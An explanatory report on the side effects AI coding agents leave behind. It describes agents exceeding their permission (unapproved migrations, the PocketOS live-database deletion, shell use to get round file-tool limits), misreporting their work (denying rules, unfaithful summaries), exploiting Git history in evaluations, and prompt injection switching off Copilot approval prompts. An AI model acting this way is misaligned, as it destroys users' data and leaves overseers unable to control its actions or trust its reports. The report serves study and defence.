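A database migration is a script that changes how a database is organised, for instance by adding a column to a table. Suppose an agent uses one to add a column while testing an idea, then abandons the idea and deletes the script. The code is back to its earlier state, but the database still has the new column. If the column requires a value and has no default, the old code can no longer add records to that table, because it doesn't supply one. In one report listed by Zhong and colleagues, Claude Code wrote and applied a migration without permission, against the project's written rules, and at first denied that those rules existed.

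Interrupted work on files can be harder to notice, because an incomplete file may have the right name and be in the right place. A script that checks only whether the file exists will treat it as finished. Zhong and colleagues found files cut to zero bytes, source code replaced by placeholders, and real content replaced by invented data. In the worst case of this kind, Anthropic's agent Cowork copied a folder of legal documents stored in iCloud. The local files were empty stand-ins for the online versions, so the copies were empty too. Cowork then deleted the originals, losing 110 documents.

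### How cleanup gets lost

Agents often don't clean up because they have moved on to a new theory of the problem. For example, once an agent decides that the database isn't at fault, its next tool calls pursue the new theory. The agent may also not know whether an earlier change helped, and finding out would take another test run.

A time limit can prevent cleanup that the agent had planned. Scripts commonly delete their temporary files and stop their helper programs at the end, so if a script runs too long, the harness kills it before it cleans up. The helper programs may keep running, depending on how the harness kills the script. The timeout message that the agent receives normally doesn't list what the script had created.

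Interrupting an agent can also leave the project or the agent's shell in the wrong state. While the agent was editing, Cline's system for saving earlier versions temporarily renamed the project's `.git` folder, which contains its history. When something interrupted the editing, the folder kept the temporary name and the project appeared to have no history. In another report, a user interrupted Claude Code, and its shell lost track of the folder it was in. A command meant to empty a build folder then ran in the project's main folder.

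In a long session, the harness's summary of the conversation can also omit the names of files the agent created. Both studies count a similar problem, the loss of instructions or earlier facts, but neither counts lost file names directly. Zhong and colleagues found that instructions lost from the context contributed to 28 of their 290 reports. They point out that a better model alone can't solve this, because the model no longer receives the instruction. Another report on their list describes a debugging session in which Claude Code gradually lost track of the context, repeatedly broke its instructions, reversed earlier fixes and made many unwanted changes to files.

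The problem may be getting less common. Al Hasan and Biswas tagged 16 cases of what they call contextual forgetting in October 2025 and seven in December, while their monthly total for all tags rose from 99 to 179, so the share fell from about 16% to 4%. They suggest that models with room for longer conversations may explain the drop, but they couldn't check because the reports don't consistently name the model.

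### Leftover secrets and exposed services

Debugging a failed login or a rejected request often involves real credentials, and each tool that handles a credential may store a copy. Al Hasan and Biswas describe a case from late 2025 in which a user asked Claude Code to find out why a web service was returning an authorisation error. The agent searched the user's machine for credentials, found some in `.env.server`, and put them into a request to the service. The credentials ended up in an external provider's logs, where deleting the agent's local files wouldn't remove them.

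A harness can leave credentials behind without any decision by the model. Users can set Codex to keep its login details in the operating system's protected password store. According to a report on Zhong and colleagues' list, when that store failed, Codex saved the details in a plain text file without telling the user. Other accounts on the machine might have been able to read the file, which stayed there after its credentials were out of date. In another report, Claude Code displayed the contents of three credential files in the conversation, exposing at least eight tokens and passwords to anyone who can open a saved copy of it.

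Open ports and debug settings left on are also a plausible risk. An agent may make a test server reachable from other machines to rule out a network problem, or switch on detailed error pages, which can show code and settings to anyone who visits the site. None of the 290 summaries describes an agent leaving either in place, nor do the examples that Al Hasan and Biswas published. The risk is inferred from how such servers work, and how often agents cause it is unknown.

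There is better evidence that weakened approval settings are dangerous. Through a vulnerability recorded in 2025, instructions hidden in material that GitHub Copilot processed could change the editor's settings file and switch off approval prompts. An attacker could then run commands on the user's machine. An attacker made the change in that case, but a user or agent that switches off the prompts during troubleshooting and does not restore them removes the same protection.

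### The study of 290 public reports

Zhong and colleagues collected 205 of their reports from GitHub issues, 31 from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blogs and 11 from the US government's database of software vulnerabilities. The reports cover 13 harnesses, and more than half are about Claude Code (97) or Codex (61). They left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly requested the destructive action. They classed 158 reports as confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrated attacks, and 83 as weaknesses that had not been shown to cause harm.

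They first labelled 100 reports by hand to settle the definitions. An agent then labelled all 290. They compared its labels with their own for the first 100, reviewed its output, and revised the definitions as they went. They don't give an agreement rate. The impact figures cover the 207 incidents and attacks, and each row leaves out reports without the relevant information.

| Aspect of the report | Findings |
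|---|---|
| What the agent did | Wrote to files 44%, deleted files 39%, leaked secrets 17% |
| Where the harm occurred | Outside the project 42% |
| How the agent reacted | Carried on as if nothing were wrong 68%, recognised the harm and apologised 21%, made false statements about what had happened 11% |
| When the user noticed | Immediately 83%, later 10%, never 8% |
| Whether recovery was possible | Not fully 40% (23% lost everything, 17% lost part), easily 31%, with substantial effort 29% |

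These percentages come from public reports, so they can't be used to estimate the rate of harm per session, and they almost certainly undercount harmless clutter. The sample also over-represents damage that is obvious at once, as the 83% suggests. Security researchers reported the 8% of cases that the affected user never noticed, which typically involved stolen credentials.

Harness shortcomings contributed to 218 of the 290 reports, model errors to 168, and the way users approved actions to 105, with some reports having several causes. Many of the reports complain about permission prompts or sandboxes and describe no damage to files, which probably raises the harness's share.

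The model's most common error was taking an action that didn't match what the user wanted (130 reports). In 76 of these, it pursued the wrong goal, and in 50 it understood the task but went beyond its scope. In 56 reports, the model didn't follow an explicit instruction, and in 38 of those it simply ignored it. Users therefore can't fully rely on telling an agent to clean up after itself.

Agents used the shell to get around limits on the harness's built-in file tools in 77 reports. In 52, a filter checked a command's text but did not detect what the command would do. Automatic approval was involved in 80 reports, and in 31 the prompt didn't give the user enough information to decide. In response, Zhong and colleagues built a filesystem that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them.

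### Changes to the host environment among 547 failures

Al Hasan and Biswas studied a broader set of failures, including some unrelated to files. Three language models picked out 789 candidates from the GitHub issues, and people confirmed 547 of them as failures. The researchers sorted these into 33 types of risk, and one issue can belong to several types. The types below are the most relevant to leftovers.

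| Type of failure | Issues | Share of 547 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint violation | 221 | 40.4% | Breaking an explicit instruction |
| Destructive operation | 134 | 24.5% | Permanently deleting data, code or system files without authorisation |
| Authorisation bypass | 100 | 18.3% | Getting around access limits |
| Contextual forgetting | 89 | 16.3% | Losing track of the state of the work or earlier instructions |
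| Deception | 86 | 15.7% | Claiming, without evidence, to have done something |
| Secrets leakage | 44 | 8.0% | Exposing credentials or other sensitive data |
| Environment corruption | 24 | 4.4% | Changing the operating system or deployment process so that the machine or release pipeline stops working |
| Resource exhaustion | 14 | 2.6% | Using so much computing capacity that systems crash |
| Evasive repair | 13 | 2.4% | Hiding an error without fixing its cause |

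Environment corruption is the closest category to the leftovers in this section, but its definition is narrow. An unneeded package or a loosened permission counts only if it stops the machine or the release pipeline from working. In Al Hasan and Biswas's example, an agent moving a service reorganised the workspace without permission and broke the links between its parts.

The researchers also recorded what the agent did in each case, and unwanted changes are far more common in that record. They counted 155 unauthorised modifications during bug fixing and another 155 during setup and configuration. These counts include changes to code and don't separate failed attempts from the final fix, so the number of leftovers among them is unknown.

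About 60% of the 547 failures had high or critical severity. The share was 65.1% for bug fixing and 68.4% for setup and configuration. These are shares of reported failures, so they don't show how risky each kind of task is.

The two studies also aren't fully independent. Both draw heavily on GitHub issues about Claude Code from overlapping periods, so some incidents may appear in both. Both find that agents often fail to report the damage they cause, but this agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if the samples were separate.

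## Why leftovers matter more on shared systems

A shared system is a machine, repository, cluster or account that other people, agents or later sessions also use. A leftover there can break work unrelated to the agent's task, and the people affected may not know that the agent's session ever took place. On a machine that only one person uses, a leftover mostly affects that person, who at least knows that an agent worked there.

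### What sharing adds

Other people can come to depend on a leftover. In the invented sales-report example, the agent left the database timeout at 60 seconds instead of 5. If a colleague then added a report that takes 40 seconds to produce, restoring the original timeout would break it. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) records a real case in which a sub-agent, an agent that another agent starts to do part of its task, replaced the machine's copy of Git. Later commands in the same run used the replacement.

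Agents that share a system can collide over names, ports and locks. In another run that Li and colleagues examined, two sub-agents both kept test files in the folder `/tmp/t1`. Each deleted the folder and created its own version, and one of them carried on with the other's files without noticing. Cursor, the code editor company, had agents use locks to claim tasks from a shared file. Some agents held the locks too long or never released them. Even when the locks worked properly, waiting for them slowed 20 agents to the output of two or three.

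Users of a shared machine may also share its storage. The 696-gigabyte log mentioned earlier would fill many shared disks, and then nobody could save anything. Small files can cause problems too, because many disks can hold only a fixed number of files, and clusters often cap the number per user or group. According to yurukusa's *Prevent Claude Code Temp File Accumulation*, an unofficial guide, a full disk can leave Claude Code's settings file empty, which erases the user's login tokens. On a shared machine, that user may have played no part in filling the disk.

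Other users of a shared system may be able to read leftover files. Claude Code's `/copy` command used to save the agent's response to `/tmp/claude/response.md`, where anyone with an account on the machine could read it. According to GitLab's advisory, the response could contain passwords or other secrets. Because the file's name never changed, another user could also put a link in its place and make the command overwrite a different file. OSV's *CVE-2026-46406* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, rates the severity as medium. An attacker needs an account on the same machine, so the flaw hardly matters on a computer with one user. Anthropic has since fixed it.

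It can be hard to tell who a file belongs to. Linux records which account owns a file, but an agent normally works under its user's account, so the record doesn't show whether the person or the agent created the file, or in which session. If a team shares one account, the record doesn't show which team member was responsible either. People then have good reason to leave unfamiliar files alone, since deleting something a colleague needs is usually worse than keeping clutter. Agents can also misjudge ownership. In one report that Zhong and colleagues collected, a user asked an agent to delete only the files it had created, but it deleted all of the project's code.

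Undoing one party's changes can undo another's. Developers often abandon an experiment by having Git restore every file to its last committed version. tianpan.co's *Two Writers, One Working Tree* (2026) points out that developers who do this assume nobody else is editing the same folder. techfordev's *5 Claude Code Instances in Parallel with git worktree* describes a case in which one of several agents sharing a folder ran `git stash`, which sets aside all uncommitted changes, before fetching updates. Git doesn't record who made an uncommitted change, so it also set aside the edits another agent was making, and that agent's work was lost.

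### Several agents in one working directory

Li and colleagues gave each of three coding agents 354 programming tasks, once with permission to start sub-agents and once without. The agents were GPT-5.4 in Codex, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code and Kimi K3 in Kimi Code. Annotators read all 1,062 runs in which the agents could start sub-agents and found 804 coordination failures in 650 of them.

A third of the failures (267) involved shared files or a shared environment. In 213 of these, agents wrote to the same or related files without coordinating. In the other 54, about one for every 20 runs, one agent changed part of the environment that another was using, as with `/tmp/t1` and the replaced copy of Git. Many of the 267 were collisions between agents that were still working, so the figure isn't a count of leftovers.

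Agents that run out of time can leave half-finished work in the shared folder. In one task, Kimi Code had to rebuild a program for processing biological sequences and started 20 sub-agents. The main agent assumed they had two hours, but the whole task had a 40-minute limit. When time ran out, 18 sub-agents were still working, and five of those had written source files but had not reported that they were done. Anyone taking over the folder would have to work out which files were complete.

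Sharing a folder also makes trial and error less reliable. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) warns that two sessions in one folder can end up checking their work against files that keep changing. If another agent edits the code between a change and its test, the test may pass or fail because of that edit, and the agent running the test may then keep a useless change or abandon a correct one.

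Telling agents to keep to their own files isn't enough to protect shared work. In *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a manager agent divide programming projects among up to four other agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6. When only instructions kept the agents apart, they often disobeyed and silently overwrote each other's work. These teams passed 65.4% of a project's tests on average, compared with 66.4% for a single agent. When each agent had a separate working copy, which postpones conflicts until someone merges the copies, the average was 63.8%.

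Their own system, STORM, scored 82.5% with all agents in one folder. It records which version of each file an agent has read. If any of those files has changed by the time the agent tries to write, STORM rejects the write and gives the agent the current content so it can try again.

STORM prevents an agent from unknowingly overwriting newer work, but it doesn't identify leftovers. Agents see each other's edits immediately, including those from an attempt that is about to fail, and a version number doesn't show whether an edit is meant to last. The checks cover only file edits, so they wouldn't detect a server that an agent forgot to stop. *AgentRoom* (2026) describes a shared workspace that merges every edit automatically, so no edits are lost, but if two agents define a function in incompatible ways, both definitions stay in the file and the program no longer compiles.

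### Build servers reused between jobs

A build server compiles and tests code, typically whenever someone submits a change. Some teams use a fresh machine for each job. Others save time by reusing one machine that already has the downloaded packages and earlier build results, but that machine also keeps anything else the previous jobs left behind.

A leftover can make a faulty job pass. If an agent installs a package on the server while testing an idea, a later project may use that package without listing it as a requirement. The project then builds on this server but fails on any machine without the package. A leftover can also make a sound job fail, for instance if a forgotten test server is still using the port the job needs. The job passes when the team reruns it on another machine, so they may conclude that it is unreliable.

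An agent asked to fix such a failure may spend several attempts editing correct code, and each attempt can leave more changes on the server. The sub-agent that replaced Git did so in a single benchmark run, but on a reused build server, the same change could affect every later job that called Git until someone repaired the machine. Wiping the server after each job would prevent this, but it would also remove the stored packages and build results that make reuse worthwhile.

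### Research clusters and shared staging environments

A research cluster is a group of computers that many scientists use at once, each with an ordinary account that can't change other people's files. Programs that always use the same folder name are a common problem there. The blogger alm0stsurely (2026) describes an example in OpenFold3, a program that predicts protein structures. The first person to run it creates the folder `/tmp/of3_colabfold_msas`, and by default only that person can write to it. When a second person runs the program, it tries to write to the same folder and crashes. Most developers don't notice the problem because they test on machines with one user.

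Agent harnesses have the same fault. DESY's *Codex VS Code Extension on Maxwell Cluster* (2026) is a support request from a German research centre's computing cluster. The user couldn't start Codex's editor extension because another user owned the folder `/tmp/codex-ipc`. In a post on Cursor's forum, *Recent update's sandbox feature breaks cursor on multi-user machines*, a user reports that the first person to use Cursor on a machine creates `/tmp/cursor-sandbox-cache`, and everyone else gets a permission error. The agent then keeps trying to set up the sandbox. The harness creates these folders during normal use, so they appear even if every troubleshooting attempt succeeds. Adding the user's name to the folder name would avoid the collision.

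A staging environment is a copy of a live service where developers try out changes before customers get them. Colleagues often share one, so if an agent turns off a check there and doesn't turn it back on, someone else's faulty change may pass its tests and fail only in the live service. A staging environment may also share accounts, credentials or storage with the live service, in which case mistakes there can affect customers directly.

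### The PocketOS case

In April 2026, an agent troubleshooting credentials in a staging environment deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. This account comes mainly from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by PocketOS founder Jer Crane.

According to Crane, the agent was running in Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task it found credentials that didn't match and decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway. It searched for an API token, a key that lets a program send commands to Railway, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. It sent a single delete command, which Railway carried out without asking for confirmation. The volume held the live database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

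The local fix caused a loss on the live service because the token worked in both environments. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses, and says he didn't know it could also delete live data. He writes that Railway's tokens can't be restricted to particular operations or environments. In Railway's response, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab disagrees in part. Tokens limited to one project or one environment already existed, but the setup process didn't make the choice clear, and this token covered the whole account. A token limited to the staging environment should not have been able to delete the live database.

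The backups were on the same volume as the data. According to Railway's documentation, which Crane quotes, wiping a volume deletes all its backups. The newest backup he could still use was three months old. The next morning, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental businesses had no record of them. PocketOS restored the old backup and began reconstructing newer bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

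Railway later recovered the data, as Crane confirmed on 27 April in a post quoted by Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Abdelwahab explains that Railway also keeps off-site copies in case of disaster, and that the deletion had made the customer's own backups look unavailable. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion sent by a program took effect immediately. A Railway employee explained the same difference in the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), after another customer lost a volume on 13 April. Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to both.

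When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and hadn't checked whether other environments used the volume. The agent produced this explanation afterwards, so it may not describe what led to the command. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab explains whether both environments used the volume or the agent picked the wrong volume.

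The deletion destroyed data and left nothing behind, so it isn't an example of a leftover. The token is closer to one, although a person put it in the file where an agent working on something else found it. It gave far more access than its purpose required.

### Sessions that inherit each other's state

Even if only one person uses a project, each session shares it with the sessions before and after. *Lecture 12. Clean Handoff at the End of Every Session*, from walkinglabs' course on building harnesses, argues that a new session can't easily tell which parts of the code are intentional and which are temporary. The new session also has its own task, so it tends to ignore the leftovers and build on top of them. This makes them harder to remove, because newer code may rely on them.

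Leftovers also become harder to detect. If someone compares the project before and after the second session, the first session's leftovers won't appear as changes, because they were already there.

Saved approvals also carry over, sometimes beyond the folder where the user gave them. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, when a user tells Claude Code not to ask again about a command, that approval generally applies in every working copy of the repository, except on Windows. A later session can therefore run the command without asking, even in a separate copy meant to isolate its work.

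### Contamination between evaluation runs

Developers measure an agent's ability by running it on many tasks, often several times each, and counting the successes. If the runs reuse a machine or a folder, each run can inherit what earlier ones left there. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that in some internal evaluations, Claude gained an unfair advantage on certain tasks by examining the Git history from previous runs.

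Leftovers can also lower scores. Anthropic warns that leftover files, cached data and exhausted resources can make several runs fail together for reasons unrelated to the agent's ability, and advises developers to start each run in a clean environment. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* found that scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, differed by 6 percentage points between the most and least generous resource settings. Anthropic varied the resources deliberately, but processes left running by earlier runs would also take memory and computing time from later ones.

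When runs affect each other, an average score is less precise than it would be from the same number of independent runs. If an agent succeeds in 75% of 100 independent runs, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 100), or 4.3 percentage points. If the outcomes of any two runs have a correlation of *ρ*, the standard error is √(1 + 99*ρ*) times as large. Even a weak correlation of 0.1 raises it to 14.3 points, about the same as for nine independent runs.

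Leftovers also distort measures of reliability. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time should succeed in all three of three independent runs about 42% of the time (0.75³). If leftovers from the first run fully determined the outcome of the other two, the figure would be 75%, and the agent would look much more consistent than it is.

### When leaving them alone is reasonable

Most of these problems disappear if a single agent works on a machine that someone deletes afterwards. Nobody will run into the agent's scratch files, stray packages or open ports. Cleaning up would require extra tool calls, which take time and money, and the agent might delete a file it still needs for the task.

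Prisma, a company that makes database software, makes a similar distinction in its rules for agents. An agent must get a person's confirmation before it deletes data, except in a throwaway database created for the current task, which it may reset without asking. When a task needs a database, the agent should create a new one rather than use the one named in the project's settings file.

Cleanup can also destroy evidence. A log from a failed attempt may record which causes the agent has ruled out, and a stuck process may show where a program hangs. In its multi-agent experiments, Cursor logged all messages, actions and command output so that its staff could replay sessions and look for patterns. NIST, the US standards institute, gives the example of SWE-bench, where a loophole involving projects' Git history affected the evaluation. Because SWE-bench had kept logs and trajectories, others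 could later assess how much the loophole had influenced the published results.

Records like these can be stored elsewhere, so preserving evidence doesn't require keeping a shared machine as the agent left it. But a trajectory contains only what the agent's tools returned. If a log file or the state of a stuck process might explain a fault, someone has to save it before deleting the machine.

Deleting an agent's machine removes only what is on it. Unneeded lines in a patch still reach the shared repository, and a cloud server the agent rented keeps running up a bill. If the next task needs the same setup, people may also keep a machine they meant to discard, and the next session then starts with everything that seemed safe to leave there.

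## Finding out what an agent changed

The simplest way to find an agent's leftovers is to record the state of the system before and after the session and list the differences. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks in simulated business services, works this way. It compares all the service's data before and after a task and lists the records that the agent added, deleted or changed. Each task has a predefined set of expected changes. Any other change counts as a side effect, and the agent scores zero for the task, even if it did everything the user asked.

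This works because each task runs in its own sandbox, where the benchmark can read all the data and nobody else is making changes. But on an ordinary machine, no single list covers all the files, packages, processes and remote resources, and other people and programs keep changing things while the agent works.

### What Git shows and what it leaves out

Most software projects already use Git, which makes part of the comparison easy. According to Git's manual, `git status` lists files that differ from the last commit (the last saved version) and new files that Git doesn't track yet. Suppose the sales-report project from the invented example is in Git, with a rule to ignore log files. After the agent's session, `git status --short --ignored` would print:

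```
 M config.yaml
 M report.py
?? debug_db.py
!! debug.log
```

`M` stands for a modified file, `??` for a new file and `!!` for an ignored one. Without the `--ignored` option, Git leaves out the last line. `git diff`, which shows the changed lines, would cover only the first two files. Moy explains in *Git diff does not detect newly added files to working tree* (2010), a thread on Git's mailing list, that `git diff` compares only files Git already knows about. The query-timing package doesn't appear in any of these lists because the agent installed it outside the project.

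Ignored files deserve attention because they are often sensitive or large, as Zhong and colleagues note. Git reads ignore rules from the project's `.gitignore` file, from a file in the user's home folder, and from `.git/info/exclude`. If an agent adds a rule in either of the last two places, new files that match it don't appear in the ordinary list, and the rule itself doesn't show up as a change.

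Git has several other blind spots:

- `git status` compares the files with the latest commit, so if the agent commits its leftovers, the list is empty. Comparing with the commit that was current before the session avoids this.
- Git records whether a file is executable but not which accounts can read or change it. It therefore can't show that `chmod -R 777` opened a folder to everyone on the machine.
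- Git doesn't track empty folders.
- The project's history is in an ordinary folder, `.git`, which the agent can delete or overwrite. Zhong and colleagues count this among the reasons why Git can't serve as a dependable record of an agent's work. A copy of the repository that the agent can't write to would still provide a baseline.

### An inventory for the rest of the system

On Linux, standard commands show most of what Git doesn't track. Someone has to run them before and after the session, and save the first results where the agent can't change them.

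| Part of the system | What to record | What can still go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Project files | The current commit and the output of `git status --short --ignored` | New contents in a file that Git was already ignoring |
| Files elsewhere | An empty marker file made at the start; afterwards, `find` with `-cnewer` lists everything changed since then | The names of deleted files, although the folders that held them are listed |
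| Settings | Copies of shell startup files and tool settings, and scheduled jobs (`crontab -l`) | Settings in files that nobody thought to copy |
| Packages | `pip freeze` for Python, `npm ls -g` for JavaScript, `dpkg -l` for Debian and Ubuntu systems | Packages in environments that nobody listed |
| Processes and ports | `ps aux` and `ss -ltnp` | Programs that started and ended during the session |
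| Remote services | The provider's list of resources and its activity log | Services that the inventory's author didn't know the agent could reach |

`find`'s `-cnewer` option is better than a search by modification date, because files unpacked from an archive often keep their old dates. It also finds files whose permissions changed. If nobody took an inventory beforehand, file dates and the start times of running processes can still narrow the search.

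### Changes that someone else made

An inventory shows that something changed but not who changed it. Suppose a shared folder contains file A when a session starts. The agent edits A and creates C while a colleague adds D.

| File | At the start | At the end | If the agent had done nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Original | Edited | Original |
| C | Absent | Present | Absent |
| D | Absent | Present | Present |

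Comparing the start with the end shows three differences, including D, which makes it look as if the agent created D. Restoring the starting state would then delete the colleague's file. Comparing the end with the last column gives the right answer, A and C, but nobody can simply look that column up, because it describes something that never happened.

Researchers faced the same problem when they tried to train agents to avoid side effects. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a numerical reward. An impact penalty lowers that reward according to how far the current state is from a baseline. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) showed that a badly chosen baseline can teach the agent to do harm.

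One of their test worlds is a small grid with a conveyor belt that carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. The agent only has to walk to a goal square, which it can do without touching the dish. With the starting state as the baseline, two of the three penalties they tested led the agent to take the sushi off the belt, while an agent with no penalty usually left it alone. Once the customer has eaten the dish, the agent can no longer reach some states or goals that it could reach at the start, and these two penalties count that loss against the agent even though it didn't cause it. An agent that deletes the colleague's file D makes the same mistake of interfering with a change it didn't cause.

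An inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing all along. It solved the sushi problem but caused another. In a second grid, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. A troubleshooting agent with this incentive might repair a crashed server, pass the test, and crash the server again.

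Krakovna and colleagues therefore favour a stepwise inaction baseline, which compares the current situation with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent is then penalised once for each action, when it receives the reward for it, so it gains nothing by reversing the action later. To count delayed damage, the method also has to predict how both situations would develop if the agent did nothing more.

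Their measure of deviation, relative reachability, is

`d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)`

Here `s` is the present state and `s′` is the baseline. `S` is the set of all possible states, `|S|` is the number of states, and the sum runs over every state `x` in `S`. `R(s; x)` measures how easily the agent can get from `s` to `x`, from 0 (impossible) to 1 (already there). The `max` ensures that only losses of reachability count. In the simplest version, `R` is 1 for any state the agent can eventually reach. If there are ten possible states and an action makes four of them unreachable, the penalty is 0.4.

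That version would penalize the agent for overwriting the only copy of a file, but not for leaving behind the script `debug_db.py`, because the agent could still delete it. The measure therefore detects destruction but misses most leftovers. Another version treats a state as less reachable the more steps it takes to get there, so it would add a small penalty for the script.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, proposed a related penalty based on how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve a set of goals other than its own, compared with doing nothing. According to Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), this prevented side effects in simple environments even when the other goals were random, without anyone having to specify what counted as a side effect.

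These penalties haven't become practical tools for agents that use a shell. Krakovna and colleagues write that the exact form of relative reachability is "not tractable" in anything more complex than a grid world. The exact form compares every pair of states and needs a simulator to work out what would have happened without the agent. Nobody can list the possible states of a real computer, and no simulator could predict that a colleague was about to save D. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) adds that the measures require observable states, while advanced agents work in environments that nobody can observe completely. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, point out that Turner's penalty requires calculating how well the agent could do at every other goal, and offers no principled way to set the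 penalty's weight.

Penalties for one specific harm are easier to build. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), language-model agents could do favours for another team, but some favours harmed a third team that wasn't present. Among the favours designed as traps, a penalty for harming the absent team cut the rate of harm from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also made the agents less helpful, reducing the share of favours they granted from 77.5% to 70.5%. The researchers knew which harm to penalise because they had built the traps, whereas someone looking for leftovers usually doesn't know what to look for.

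### The agent's summary

Recording who made each change removes the need to guess what would have happened without the agent. The most convenient record is the agent's own final message, but it leaves out most of what the agent did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared final messages with logs from real coding sessions. On average, a message referred to 9.4% of the agent's actions. The median session had 59 actions, and the median message made four claims. Many of the actions only read files, so these figures don't show what share of the changes went unmentioned.

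Their other main result bears more directly on failed attempts. The further an agent departed from its stated plan, the more its final message tended to resemble the plan instead of what it had done (a correlation of 0.55 across 2,327 sessions). An agent that tries three ideas could therefore report its work as if it had gone straight to the solution. The comparison is crude because it uses only the order of broad types of action, such as reading, writing and running commands, and because four claims are few to compare.

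Some summaries are also wrong. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports for *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* and found that 37% made at least one claim that the session's records contradicted or didn't support. They also studied 339 such claims where the agent had admitted the problem after a user objected, and 69% of these overstated success. In one case, the agent claimed that its repair would create the missing database tables, but the repair code skipped every instruction for creating them because each block of instructions began with a comment.

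Both studies drew their sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection, so they don't independently confirm each other. Even a summary with no false claims can omit every leftover. In the sales-report example, everything the agent told the user was true.

### The command log

The harness's log of tool calls doesn't depend on what the agent chooses to mention. A reader can use it to check a claim such as "all tests pass". In one of Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's examples, the agent made this claim after only searching the text of the test files. Yang and colleagues automated such checks with GPT-6 Astra. Their checker scored 93% on 419 reports, about 13 percentage points more than the same model when they simply asked it to find false claims. (The score gives faithful and unfaithful reports equal weight.)

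But a command's text and output may reveal little about its effects. Zhong and colleagues give the example of `cargo build`, which compiles a program written in Rust. If the project uses a malicious package, its build script can read the user's login key and edit the shell's startup file, while the log would show an ordinary build. Searching the log for dangerous commands is also unreliable, because there are so many ways to do the same thing. A search for `rm` would miss files deleted with `unlink`, `find -delete` or a line of Python.

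Logs are more informative when each tool does one well-defined thing. *Task Success Is Not Enough* could detect side effects from the record of tool calls alone, because a call to send an email or change a ticket specifies the effect. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, also lets a tool's provider label it as read-only or destructive (*Small agents should know what their tools do*, 2026). But the standard treats these labels as hints, so a tool wrongly labelled read-only can still change data.

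### Changes observed by the operating system

Programs normally read and write files through the operating system's kernel, so a monitor there can record what a command does even when the command's text doesn't make that clear. *AgentSight* (2025) records both an agent's requests to the kernel and its messages to the model, which helps connect a change to the agent's reason for making it.

Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, built a monitor that traces which files and processes an agent has influenced. It marks the agent's process and passes the mark on by four rules:

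1. A program started by a marked program is marked too.
2. A file becomes marked when a marked program writes to it.
3. A program becomes marked when it reads a marked file.
4. When a marked program ends, the program that started it becomes marked.

In the shared-folder example, A and C would be marked. D would be marked only if the colleague's editor had opened a marked file, for example if the colleague read the agent's version of A and then saved D from the same editor. The record would still show which program wrote D. Because a mark means that the agent may have influenced a file, someone has to check the record before deleting anything.

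In a controlled test, the monitor reconstructed a chain of events across several programs that was missing from the agent's own log. The monitor slowed the tested workloads by 0.2% to 3.5%. It follows only processes and ordinary files, so it wouldn't reveal a cloud server the agent rented. It could also miss a database column the agent added by sending a command to a server that was already running, because the server would make the change itself.

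Observed changes show what happened, the log shows which command was running at the time, and the agent's messages may explain why the agent ran it. *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (2026) describes a test system that uses all three to judge agents.

### Eleven tasks with hidden side effects

Zhong and colleagues tested whether agents notice harm more often when they see a list of the files each command changed. They prepared 11 small projects, each with a routine command that also did something destructive. For example, a code formatter deleted documentation, and a packaging command deleted the source code. Three commands ran a short, readable script, five hid the damage behind other scripts, and three were compiled programs without source code. The request mentioned only the routine job.

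Without the list, four widely used agents produced these results:

| Harness and model | Harm done | Asked the user | Command didn't run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| Copilot CLI with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 9 | 0 | 2 |

Codex's result looks better than it is. Its sandbox blocked every command, and Codex then asked for permission to run the command outside the sandbox without mentioning the hidden damage, so a user could easily have agreed. Claude Code and Copilot each asked once, after examining what the command would do. Claude Code reconstructed the code of a compiled program, and Copilot read the packaging scripts.

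The researchers then ran Claude Code, with the same model, on YoloFS, their filesystem that holds back changes until the user accepts them. After each command, the agent saw which files the command had created, changed or deleted, and could restore the files to their earlier state. The prompt didn't tell it to look for damage. In eight tasks, it noticed the harm and undid it. For instance, when the packaging command deleted the source code, the agent restored the files and then traced the deletion through three levels of scripts.

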